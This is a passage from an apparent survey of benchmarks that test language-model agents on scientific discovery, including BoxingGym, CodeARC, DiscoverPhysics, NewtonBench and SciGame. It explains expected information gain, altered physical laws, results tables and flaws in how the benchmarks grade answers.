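The black boxes described so far always give the same output for the same input. *BoxingGym* (Gandhi, Li and colleagues, 2025) hides probabilistic programs, so the same experiment can turn out differently each time. Its ten environments come from published scientific models. In one, the agent measures the lengths of dugongs (large sea mammals) of different ages to learn how they grow. In others, it tracks the spread of a disease or offers a simulated person a choice between a small reward now and a larger one later. After up to ten experiments, the agent has to predict new outcomes.

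The benchmark scores the experiments themselves by expected information gain (EIG). EIG is the information gain from the blicket test, averaged over all the results an experiment could have, so one can calculate it before running the experiment:

$$\text{EIG}(d) = \mathbb{E}_{y}\bigl[\,H[p(\theta)] - H[p(\theta \mid y, d)]\,\bigr].$$

Here d is the experiment, y is its result, and θ is the unknown quantities in the hidden program. H is entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. It is 1 when there are two equally likely possibilities and 0 when there is no uncertainty.

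Suppose a disease spreads either fast or slowly, and both are equally likely. The agent can test one person on a day of its choice. By day 2, the person has a 90% chance of being infected if the disease is fast and a 10% chance if it is slow. Whatever a test that day shows, one of the two possibilities will then have a probability of 90%. This reduces the entropy from 1 bit to 0.47 bits, so the expected information gain (EIG) is 0.53 bits.

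By day 44, the person is almost certainly infected if the disease is fast, and has a 90% chance of being infected if it is slow. A negative test would show that the disease is slow, but it has a probability of only 5%. A positive test, which has a probability of 95%, moves the probabilities of fast and slow only from 50–50 to 53–47, leaving 0.998 bits of uncertainty. The EIG is therefore 1 − 0.95 × 0.998, or about 0.05 bits, a tenth of the EIG of testing on day 2.

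Gandhi and colleagues compare the expected information gain (EIG) of each experiment an agent chose with that of the best of 100 random experiments, and call the difference the agent's regret. GPT-4o had the lowest regret of the six models they tested. Qwen2.5 32B chose less informative experiments but still predicted well in some environments.

This measure suits an agent that already knows the form of the hidden program and lacks only the parameter values. An agent that doesn't know the form could sensibly run an experiment to find out, for example by checking whether infections level off, but EIG about the parameter values would not measure what it learned about the form.

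### Knowledge, model size and prediction

Besides GPT-4o and Qwen2.5 32B, Gandhi and colleagues tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Qwen2.5 7B and two sizes of OpenThinker, a model trained to reason about mathematics and code. They ran each model five times in each environment. The larger models did better than the smaller ones, and the Qwen models did better than OpenThinker. Gandhi and colleagues suggest that training on narrow problems with checkable answers may have weakened some of OpenThinker's broader abilities.

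BoxingGym measures prediction error on a scale where zero is as good as always guessing the average outcome, and negative values are better. The models scored below zero on population growth and the spread of disease. In the environment with immediate and delayed rewards, their predictions remained poor, and GPT-4o's error rose as it ran more experiments.

In BoxingGym, agents often made worse predictions when they were told what they were studying than when they got the same task as bare numbers. In some cases, the description led a model to make a strong assumption, such as that a signal fades evenly in all directions from the origin, and the model kept that assumption even when the results contradicted it. BoxingGym's descriptions are accurate, unlike the deliberately misleading names in REPAIR, so the problem was how the models used the descriptions.

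### Explaining a theory to a novice

Gandhi and colleagues test whether an agent has a theory that others could use, which the agent's own prediction score doesn't show. The agent, called the "scientist", writes a short explanation of its findings, and a second model, the "novice", predicts outcomes from this explanation without running any experiments. The novice is always GPT-4o, and a length limit keeps the scientist from passing on everything it saw. The theory can take any form that can be put into words, so the method doesn't require comparing equations.

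The novices did worse than the scientists who had run the experiments. Larger models' explanations helped the novices more than smaller models' did. Explanations helped most with problems like the growth of dugongs and least with moral judgements, where simulated people decide whom a self-driving car should save.

The novice, GPT-4o, can fail even when the scientist gives it a correct formula, because it has to do the calculations in text. It can also succeed partly because of what it already knows about how animals grow. When the theory is a formula or code, running it on the test cases would check more reliably whether it is right, although this wouldn't test whether the explanation is clear.

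One version of the agent, called Box's Apprentice after the statistician George Box, did write such code. GPT-4o writes a statistical model as a program, software fits the program's unknown numbers to the data, and the agent uses the fitted model to plan experiments or explain its findings. Box's Apprentice didn't reliably do better than GPT-4o alone. It tended to choose forms that were too simple, such as a straight line for a curved relationship.

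A straight line may be a reasonable choice with only ten data points, and fitting an equation can't correct its form. To find the right form, the Apprentice would have had to consider several and choose experiments that distinguish between them.

### Choosing queries by calculation on CodeARC

Chan and Cotterell (2026), in *Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors*, do this for ordinary Python code. They use CodeARC, a benchmark that Wei and colleagues introduced in 2025. It has 1,114 hidden functions of 2 to 74 lines, ranging from beginners' exercises to competition problems. The solver starts with one or ten examples and may see up to 30 in total. Chan and Cotterell's method works as follows:

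1. A language model writes 64 candidate programs based on the examples.
2. The software runs every candidate on the same 64 inputs and groups the candidates that give identical outputs.
3. It picks the input with the highest EIG, gets the hidden function's output for it, and discards every candidate that predicted something else.
4. It repeats the third step until one group has more than half of the total weight, and returns a program from that group. If too few candidates survive, the language model writes new ones.

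A candidate's weight depends on the probability the language model assigned it before any queries. Because the programs are deterministic, the EIG of a query is the entropy of the candidates' predicted outputs. If the four list programs are equally likely, [6, 9, 2, 7, 4] has an EIG of 2 bits, [7, 3, 5] has 1 bit and [1, 3, 6] has 0.

Chan and Cotterell also prove how many queries the method needs. If the right group starts with a share p of the weight and every answer provides at least γ bits, the number of queries is at most

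$$\left\lfloor \frac{1}{\gamma}\log_2\frac{1}{2p} \right\rfloor + 1.$$

For example, six queries are enough when p = 1/64 and γ = 1. But the method returns a wrong program whenever another group that fits all the answers has more initial weight than the correct group.

In the baseline, the language model chooses its own queries and decides when to stop. It gets two chances to submit a program and receive a counterexample if the program is wrong. The table shows the percentage of functions each solver recovered.

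| Model | Model alone, 1 example | With the method, 1 example | Model alone, 10 examples | With the method, 10 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 13.4 | 16.6 | 12.5 | 17.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12.9 | 21.2 | 14.2 | 27.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 14.8 | 22.9 | 15.6 | 32.2 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 6.4 | 24.0 | 11.3 | 33.2 |
| Ministral 8B | 23.9 | 17.0 | 26.4 | 22.6 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 25.0 | 33.4 | 29.9 | 41.5 |

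Five of the six models improved, and most of the gain in accuracy came from writing many candidate programs and discarding those that failed. With one example, Olmo 3 got 16% of the functions right when the software made no queries and returned a program from the largest group. It got 24% with queries, whether the inputs were random or the most informative ones. The other models also did about equally well with either kind of query. Choosing queries by EIG saved about one example per problem.

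The method also stops too soon. When it returned a program, it had seen fewer than three of its 30 examples on average. If the language models' probabilities were accurate, the stopping rule would make the returned program right more than half the time. Going by the published breakdown, it was right between 28% and 48% of the time, depending on the model. Chan and Cotterell confirm that the models put far too much weight on the group they rated most likely. Since most of the budget was left, an obvious change to try is requiring 95% of the weight instead of half.

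In another 13% to 49% of runs, no candidate fit the answers, and choosing different queries can't fix that. The six models are small and mostly date from 2024, so current models would probably write much better candidates. GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect score on the rule-discovery games of ARC-AGI-3 also suggests this.

### When two programs count as the same

All of these results depend on deciding whether the solver found the right program. Matching outputs can't prove that it did, because infinitely many programs agree on any finite set of inputs. For example, a program that returns the third number of lists with up to 1,000 items, but zero for longer ones, looks the same as one that always returns the third number unless a test includes a longer list. Analysing the code can't always settle the question either, because no algorithm can decide for every pair of programs whether they always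 give the same output.

Testing can still make a large error unlikely. A program that is wrong on 5% of inputs has a chance of 0.95⁶⁴, or about 4%, of passing 64 random tests. But a solver picks its answer from many candidates, and one of them may pass by luck. Chan and Cotterell allow for this with a bound. With probability at least 1 − δ, every program f that passes all N tests has an error rate of at most

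$$\frac{\ln(1/p(f)) + \ln(1/\delta)}{N},$$

where p(f) is the probability that the language model gave the program before any queries. If p(f) is one in a thousand and δ is 5%, passing 64 tests guarantees only that the program is wrong on no more than 15% of inputs. Bringing that down to 1% would take 990 tests. Long programs have much smaller probabilities and need even more.

The bound covers only inputs of the kind the tests used. Two programs may agree on every ordinary list and differ on an empty one. To catch such cases, Chan and Cotterell grade the final answers with a tool that searches for an input on which two programs differ. The tool often rejected programs that had matched the hidden function on a small set of inputs. As they enlarged the set from 2 to 256 inputs, fewer runs settled on the right group, but the programs from those runs were correct more often.

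Test inputs can also reveal the rule. One of the BBQ-Bench functions checks whether a string contains "ab". GPT-5.1 favored a hypothesis about repeated letters until it saw the test inputs, many of which contained "ab", then switched to the right rule. Wu and colleagues suggest having models submit the function as code or as an explanation. Code would be better, because evaluators can run it on inputs the model never sees.

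Grading descriptions with a language model, as Geng and colleagues did, avoids the leak but makes the score harder to interpret. For list programs, half of the ten points were for simplicity, so a correct but clumsy answer could score as low as five. Geng and colleagues also had GPT-4o predict outputs without stating a rule. The description and prediction scores changed with difficulty in the same way on list programs, but diverged on languages and equations. How well a model predicts a black box's output therefore does not reliably show whether it can describe the rule.

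Programs that agree on every input may work differently inside, as two sorting methods do. The difference won't matter to a spreadsheet user, but it matters more with statistical programs, as the chain and the fork in the sleep example illustrate. In *From Data to Program*, Klüttermann, Ding and Akoglu (2026) generated 96 datasets, 32 from each of three kinds of program: SCMs, Gaussian mixtures and copulas. Gaussian mixtures add up several bell curves and, with enough of them, can approximate any continuous distribution. Copulas specify each variable's distribution separately from how the variables depend on one another.

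One baseline fitted a Gaussian mixture to every dataset. For 66 of the 96 datasets, a statistical test did not distinguish the mixture's output from the original data. Only 32 of the datasets came from mixtures, so a program of the wrong kind passed the test in at least 34 cases.

Klüttermann and colleagues' own system is a small neural network, not a language model. They trained it on 54 million programs to take a table of data and write the program that generated it. Its graphs for the SCMs had an edge F1 of 0.59, compared with 0.39 for random guessing. That score is modest, but a Gaussian mixture has no causal graph at all. It can imitate the data from an SCM, but it can't be used to predict what would happen if someone changed one of the variables.

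## DiscoverPhysics and NewtonBench: finding altered laws of nature

A language model can recite Newton's law of gravitation, so experiments in a simulator that obeys this law wouldn't show whether the model had learned anything from the results. Several benchmarks therefore change the laws so that the textbook answer is wrong but a model can still find the right one from its measurements. Giving the variables random names, as in the renamed Corr2Cause items, wouldn't be enough, because a model could still recognise an inverse-square force.

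Zheng, Tam and colleagues (2025), in *NewtonBench*, altered laws from 12 areas of physics. In one of their versions of gravity, which *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) gives as an example, the force falls with the distance to the power 1.5 instead of 2. Two measurements are enough to rule out the textbook law. Suppose the force between two bodies is 8 at a distance of 1, and 1 at a distance of 4. Under an inverse-square law, the second force would have been 0.5. If the force follows some power of the distance, the exponent must be

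$$\frac{\ln(8/1)}{\ln(4/1)} = 1.5.$$

But two measurements can't show that the force follows a power of the distance. A force that halves with every unit of distance would give the same two results, so telling the two laws apart requires a third measurement.

| Distance | Inverse square | Power 1.5 | Halves with each unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 2 | 2 | 2.8 | 4 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |

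### The worlds of DiscoverPhysics

Wiemann and colleagues released DiscoverPhysics in May 2026. Unlike NewtonBench, it hides which quantities matter as well as the laws themselves. It has 22 simulated worlds in which particles move under unusual forces, and 11 of them are private so that future models can't learn them in training. The table shows six of the public worlds, with an experiment that would reveal each hidden law.

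| World | Hidden law | A revealing experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Screened force | attraction dies away exponentially with distance | measure the force at three or more distances |
| Oscillator | attraction turns into repulsion and back at regular intervals | follow a particle for a long time |
| Ether | everything also drifts in one direction | release particles on opposite sides of the source |
| Extra dimensions | the force follows different powers of distance near and far | measure at both ranges |
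| Three species | 30 particles that look alike have strengths of +1, +3 or −2 | release a probe next to one particle at a time |
| Dark matter | ten invisible particles also attract | map the force where nothing is visible |

The prompt includes a warning that the laws may differ from ours but no hint of how. In each of up to 16 rounds, the agent places particles, sets their starting velocities and chooses when to measure them. In some worlds, it also sets their charges or masses. It can use software to fit the constants in a law it proposes. Before the final law is graded, the software fits up to five constants to the agent's data, so the agent mainly needs to get the form of the law right.

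To pass, an agent must predict the paths of new particles with a squared error of less than 10% of the variance of those paths. It must also write an explanation that scores at least 9 when Claude Opus 4.6 grades it from 0 to 10 against a rubric written by people.

To get full marks for the screened force, the agent must describe the exponential decline, estimate its length scale at between 1 and 4 (the true value is 2), and explain which particle property produces the force and which resists it. An answer that treats the force as an ordinary power of distance gets 4 to 6. In one published run, DeepSeek-R1 made the same mistake as in the example above, proposing a force inversely proportional to distance to the power 1.5. The judge gave it 3, slightly less than the rubric seems to allow.

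### Eleven models, and the worlds they failed

Each model made five attempts at every world.

| Model | Attempts passed | Worlds passed at least once | Average explanation score (0 to 1) | Typical prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 26.4% | 11 of 22 | 0.61 | 0.01 |
| GPT-5.5 | 21.7% | 8 of 22 | 0.59 | 0.002 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 4.5% | 2 of 22 | 0.33 | 0.1 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 2.6% | 2 of 22 | 0.29 | 0.8 |
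| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.8% | 2 of 22 | 0.28 | 2.8 |
| Qwen3-235B | 1.0% | 1 of 22 | 0.24 | 1.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.9% | 1 of 22 | 0.29 | 6.7 |

Claude Haiku 4.5, Llama 3.3 70B and two sizes of GPT-OSS passed none of the worlds. Opus passes about a quarter in a single attempt and about half in five attempts. Wiemann and colleagues write that the strongest agents pass about half, but only Opus does. The jump in scores from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 shows how quickly such results go out of date.

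Both leading models failed every attempt at four of the public worlds, including the three-species and dark-matter worlds. In the three-species world, all ten submissions gave every particle the same strength. In the dark-matter world, no submission included invisible particles. Opus made the visible particles stronger instead, and GPT-5.5 added a general pull towards the centre or prescribed the particles' orbits. In one run, Opus measured an acceleration near some particles that was 6.7 times what the visible particles could produce, and attributed it to noise and chaotic motion.

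Unlike HypoSpace and most of the other benchmarks, these worlds require an agent to think of a cause that isn't on any list.

The choice of experiments mattered too. In one oscillator run, Opus noticed that velocities rose and fell, measured over much longer times, and found the law in four rounds. In another, it decided early that the force was constant and then measured over shorter and shorter times, over which the force does look constant.

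Wiemann and colleagues tested whether models generally choose useful experiments by running a version in which a program picks the particles' starting conditions at random. Opus and GPT-5.5 both did worse with random experiments than with their own. The open models did about equally well with either. They may choose experiments no better than chance, but their pass rates are too close to zero for the comparison to show much. Extra rounds helped Opus up to 16. GPT-5.5's pass rate stopped improving after four rounds, although its predictions kept getting more accurate.

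### Errors in both halves of the grade

Opus's lead seems to come from its explanations, which are scored by an earlier model from the same family. On the public worlds, GPT-5.5's predictions met the standard in 35 of 55 runs and Opus's in 25. Wiemann and colleagues note that the judge scored GPT-5.5's explanations higher when the agents had eight rounds or fewer, which is good evidence against a strong bias toward Opus. A small bias would still matter, because the two models' explanation scores differ by only 0.02.

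In another published example, the judge probably penalised a correct law. The world is two-dimensional, and its hidden law comes from a "fractional" variant of the gravity equation. Qwen3.5 proposed a force of about 0.16/r², and its predictions were almost perfect. The judge gave it 5 out of 10 for assuming a standard law, but ordinary gravity in two dimensions falls as 1/r, because its influence spreads over a circle instead of a sphere. The fractional equation of order one half gives a force of exactly 1/(2πr²), or about 0.159/r², and Wiemann and colleagues mention 0.159 as the theoretical constant in their analysis of this world. Qwen had apparently found the right force, though it didn't name the equation behind it.

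The computed half also has a flaw. In a world with an inverse-square force, GPT-5.5 found the right law in four of its five runs but still failed all four. One test particle flies straight through the source, where the force becomes infinite, so its path depends on how the simulator smooths out that point. One submission sent the particle far out of the scene. Claude Opus 4.7 classified such problems as the main cause of eight of GPT-5.5's 20 failed predictions. Those failures are weak evidence about whether the model can discover laws, and removing head-on paths from the test would be an easy fix.

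### NewtonBench: formulas, noise and code

NewtonBench has 324 tasks. Experts with physics olympiad backgrounds altered each law, for instance by changing an exponent, and made easy, medium and hard versions. In some tasks the model can measure the law directly, while in others the law is one part of a simple or complex system and the model can measure only the system's overall behaviour.

A language model judges whether the submitted formula is equivalent to the true one, ignoring the values of constants. It agreed with human experts in 98.3% of cases. That is reassuring, and this is a much narrower question than whether an explanation shows understanding. A program computes the second score, the error in the formula's predictions:

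$$\text{RMSLE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bigl(\ln(\hat y_i+1)-\ln(y_i+1)\bigr)^2},$$

where $y_i$ is a true value and $\hat y_i$ the prediction. The logarithms keep a few very large values from dominating the score. When all values are large, predictions that are consistently twice too high give an error of about 0.69.

The table shows how often models from 2025 found an equivalent formula when they could run code.

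| Model | Law alone, easy | Law alone, hard | Complex system, easy | Complex system, hard | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 92% | 73% | 72% | 31% | 70% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96% | 61% | 63% | 16% | 62% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85% | 15% | 40% | 2% | 38% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 78% | 24% | 39% | 2% | 37% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 47% | 4% | 11% | 3% | 12% |

Accuracy falls when either the law or the system gets harder, but the size of the drop varies widely. For Fourier's law of heat conduction, average accuracy fell from 58% in simple systems to 2% in complex ones, while for the speed of sound it fell only from 60% to 45%. A low score on a complex system may therefore be due to the system's complexity rather than the altered law.

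Noise of 0.0001, the smallest amount Zheng and colleagues tried, reduced GPT-5-mini's accuracy by 13% to 15%. If the noise is measured as a fraction of each value, it barely limits what can be inferred from the data. In the gravity example, errors of that size would shift the estimated exponent by only about 0.0001, far too little to confuse 1.5 with 2. The model's prediction error also stayed fairly stable as the noise increased. So the model probably had enough information but relied on checking whether formulas matched the data exactly, which doesn't work with noisy data.

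Access to code helped the weaker models, but GPT-5's accuracy fell from 72.9% to 69.6% and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 65.0% to 62.0%. Zheng and colleagues suggest that strong models use code to refine the first formula that fits fairly well and stop looking for others. GPT-5-mini used 69% of its code for fitting functions, compared with 28% for GPT-4.1, which used code mostly for arithmetic. They also counted words such as "alternatively" in the reasoning of two models. One model used fewer of these words when it had access to code, but the other did not. They call this evidence suggestive. The losses are only about three points, and statistical functions greatly improved results in Causal-Discovery-Bench, so these results don't show that capable agents are better off without code.

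### Checking several laws against the data

Later in 2026, Yu, Feng and colleagues ran smaller, newer models on both benchmarks in *Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration*. With an ordinary agent loop, Muse-Glimmer-30B found 66.5% of NewtonBench's formulas, close to GPT-5's result from the year before, but solved only 12.5% of the hardest tasks. Gemini 3.7 Flash found 37.7%, less than the older Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite (46.6%), but did much better than Flash-Lite on DiscoverPhysics.

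Yu and colleagues then added software that records every hypothesis and which results support or contradict it. At each step, the model proposes four laws, the software tests them on all the data so far, and the model picks one. It must review the whole record before submitting an answer. Accuracy on NewtonBench rose to 72.1% for Muse-Glimmer, 53.0% for Gemini 3.7 Flash and 60.9% for Flash-Lite.

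For Flash-Lite, about half of the gain came from proposing and testing four laws at a time. The final review and the running estimate of each hypothesis's probability added about three points each. The share of runs in which the model recognised contrary evidence but kept its hypothesis fell from 15.7% to 9.5%. A similar method, writing many candidates and discarding those that failed on the data, produced most of the improvement in CodeARC. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* reports that agents often submit a worse law than the best one they proposed, which is why testing the candidates matters.

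On DiscoverPhysics, the software cut Gemini 3.7 Flash's typical prediction error to a tenth, but the model's average explanation score fell slightly, from 0.54 to 0.51. The model passed five of 33 attempts, up from two, so the increase could easily be luck.

### SciGame: the same task with and without the familiar law

A model could score low on an altered law for at least two reasons. It may be bad at inferring laws from data, or it may be good at that but still answer with the textbook law. *SCIGAME* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) separates these explanations by pairing each original law with an altered version that has the same inputs, ranges and instructions. In one altered world, a pendulum's period depends on the mass of the bob.

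Each task comes in three forms. The model answers from prior knowledge alone, from four readings it didn't choose, or after running any number of experiments. The table covers runs on 20 historical laws, such as Ohm's and Boyle's, in which the model had to find the formula itself. It shows the percentage of these runs in which every prediction for new inputs was accurate enough.

| Model | Original: no data | Original: four readings | Original: own experiments | Altered: no data | Altered: four readings | Altered: own experiments |
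|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 57 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 20 | 95 |
| GPT-5.5 | 60 | 100 | 98 | 0 | 18 | 85 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 58 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 18 | 63 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 50 | 100 | 75 | 0 | 15 | 35 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 52 | 87 | 48 | 0 | 17 | 7 |

In the columns without data, models got more than half of the original laws right from memory but none of the altered ones, which shows that altering the laws prevents models from succeeding by recall. An ordinary physics benchmark could not have distinguished those recalled answers from discoveries.

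Zhao and colleagues suggest that familiar knowledge keeps models from accepting the altered laws. The last column contradicts this for GPT-6 Astra, which predicted the altered worlds almost as well as the original ones once it could experiment freely. A simpler explanation for the drop from 100% to 20% with four readings is that four are enough to confirm Ohm's law and determine its constant, but too few to work out an unfamiliar formula. The altered laws are also more complicated. Most seem to combine a changed exponent, a power applied to the whole result and an extra term in which two inputs interact.

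A second collection supports this explanation. It uses 24 relationships from papers published between April and September 2026, which the models are unlikely to have memorised. With four readings, Astra succeeded on 90% of the originals and 42% of the altered versions. The gap is smaller than for the historical laws, but it should have nearly disappeared if familiarity were the only cause. This comparison is rough because the two collections use different kinds of changes. A cleaner test would change only one exponent, so that the altered law is as simple as the original.

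The drop is larger for weaker models, and the procedure causes some of it. Qwen3.6 Plus got 20% of the original historical laws right without any data and none when it could run its own experiments. It had the same knowledge of physics in both versions, so it probably broke the rules of the experimental one, which require the model to make numerical forecasts from at least two hypotheses before each experiment.

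The table also doesn't show that models choose better experiments than a fixed plan does, because models choosing their own could make many more observations. Astra's longest run used 485, compared with four in the fixed version. On the altered versions of the recent relationships, Astra succeeded in 65% of runs with eight fixed readings, but had solved only 31% after eight readings of its own choosing. This second comparison favors the fixed plan, because an agent that can continue has no reason to finish by the eighth reading.

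### Accurate predictions without the exact formula

SciGame also has a stricter standard, which requires the submitted formula to match the true one exactly. On the altered historical laws, Astra made accurate predictions in 95% of runs but met this standard in 1.7%. Zhao and colleagues conclude that recovering exact formulas is the main bottleneck, and report that strong models often fit polynomials to the data.

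Some of this gap reflects real failures to find the law, since a wrong formula can still predict well over the tested range. But the strict standard also rejects answers from models that must have known the law. In an easier version of the task, the model gets one expression containing both the original and the altered formula, and only has to determine which one applies. After running its own experiments in this version, Astra predicted every result accurately, but the strict standard accepted only 80% of its answers on the original historical laws and 85% on the altered ones. Testing predictions outside the range in which the model could experiment would better distinguish finding a law from fitting a curve.

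Both standards apply to the formula. GPT-6 Astra separately scores the written explanations, including its own, and an explanation can score high even when the formula predicts poorly. On altered versions of the recent relationships, GPT-5.6 Terra's explanations averaged 0.82 out of 1 when it ran its own experiments, but its predictions were accurate enough in only 6% of runs.

Chen, Piękos and colleagues (2025) addressed the same question in *PhysGym* by controlling how much background knowledge the model receives. They found that this knowledge matters most on harder problems.

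### Exploring a room without an assignment

In DiscoverPhysics, models are told to distrust the textbook, whereas a scientist usually has to notice first that something is wrong. *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) put models in a simulated glass room with balls and boxes and asked them only to explore and report what they learned. The models had up to 100 turns to push, throw and carry objects and build measuring devices. One of the 15 scenes has normal physics, and each of the others has one altered law.

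In one scene, a constant force drives the red ball north, but pushing or throwing any object switches the force off for ten counts of the simulation's clock. Both GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.7 Flash saw the ball start moving by itself. Astra dropped its planned test, timed the delay and found the rule, while Gemini carried on with its plan.

Astra made a full discovery in 16.7% of its runs in altered scenes, and the other 11 models made none. The only judge is a language model, GPT-6.1 Sol, which checks whether each report states the law correctly and whether the experiments support every claim. Claude Opus 5, one of the 11, identified the law in 16.7% of its runs, nearly as often as Astra (19.0%), but the judge found none of its reports fully supported.

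That second check needs more scrutiny. The two models with the best-supported reports, Astra (97.6%) and GPT-5.6 Luna (38.1%), come from the same company as the judge. Opus also explored for about 86 turns, compared with Astra's 39, and a longer investigation leads to a report with more claims that can fail. Yang and colleagues used no human graders, so they can't tell whether Opus's reports were really worse. Having people grade a sample would settle this.

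The scene with normal physics tests for the opposite mistake, reporting strange physics where there is none. Altered-law benchmarks can otherwise reward a model for expecting strange physics everywhere. The judge rejected 13 of the 36 reports on this scene for false alarms or unsupported explanations. For example, DeepSeek's model concluded that a grey tile had low friction because a ball travelled further on it, but the ball had already been moving when the model pushed it.

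Yang and colleagues also told Astra that the laws might be altered and gave it a clue for each scene. Its discovery rate rose from seven of 42 runs to 12 (28.6%), but the difference could be due to chance. Raising the limit to 500 turns didn't help, because Astra still stopped after about 40. Most of its failures therefore came after it had noticed something odd. In one scene, it showed that two red balls attract each other but never tested how the attraction changes with distance, or whether other red balls attract too.
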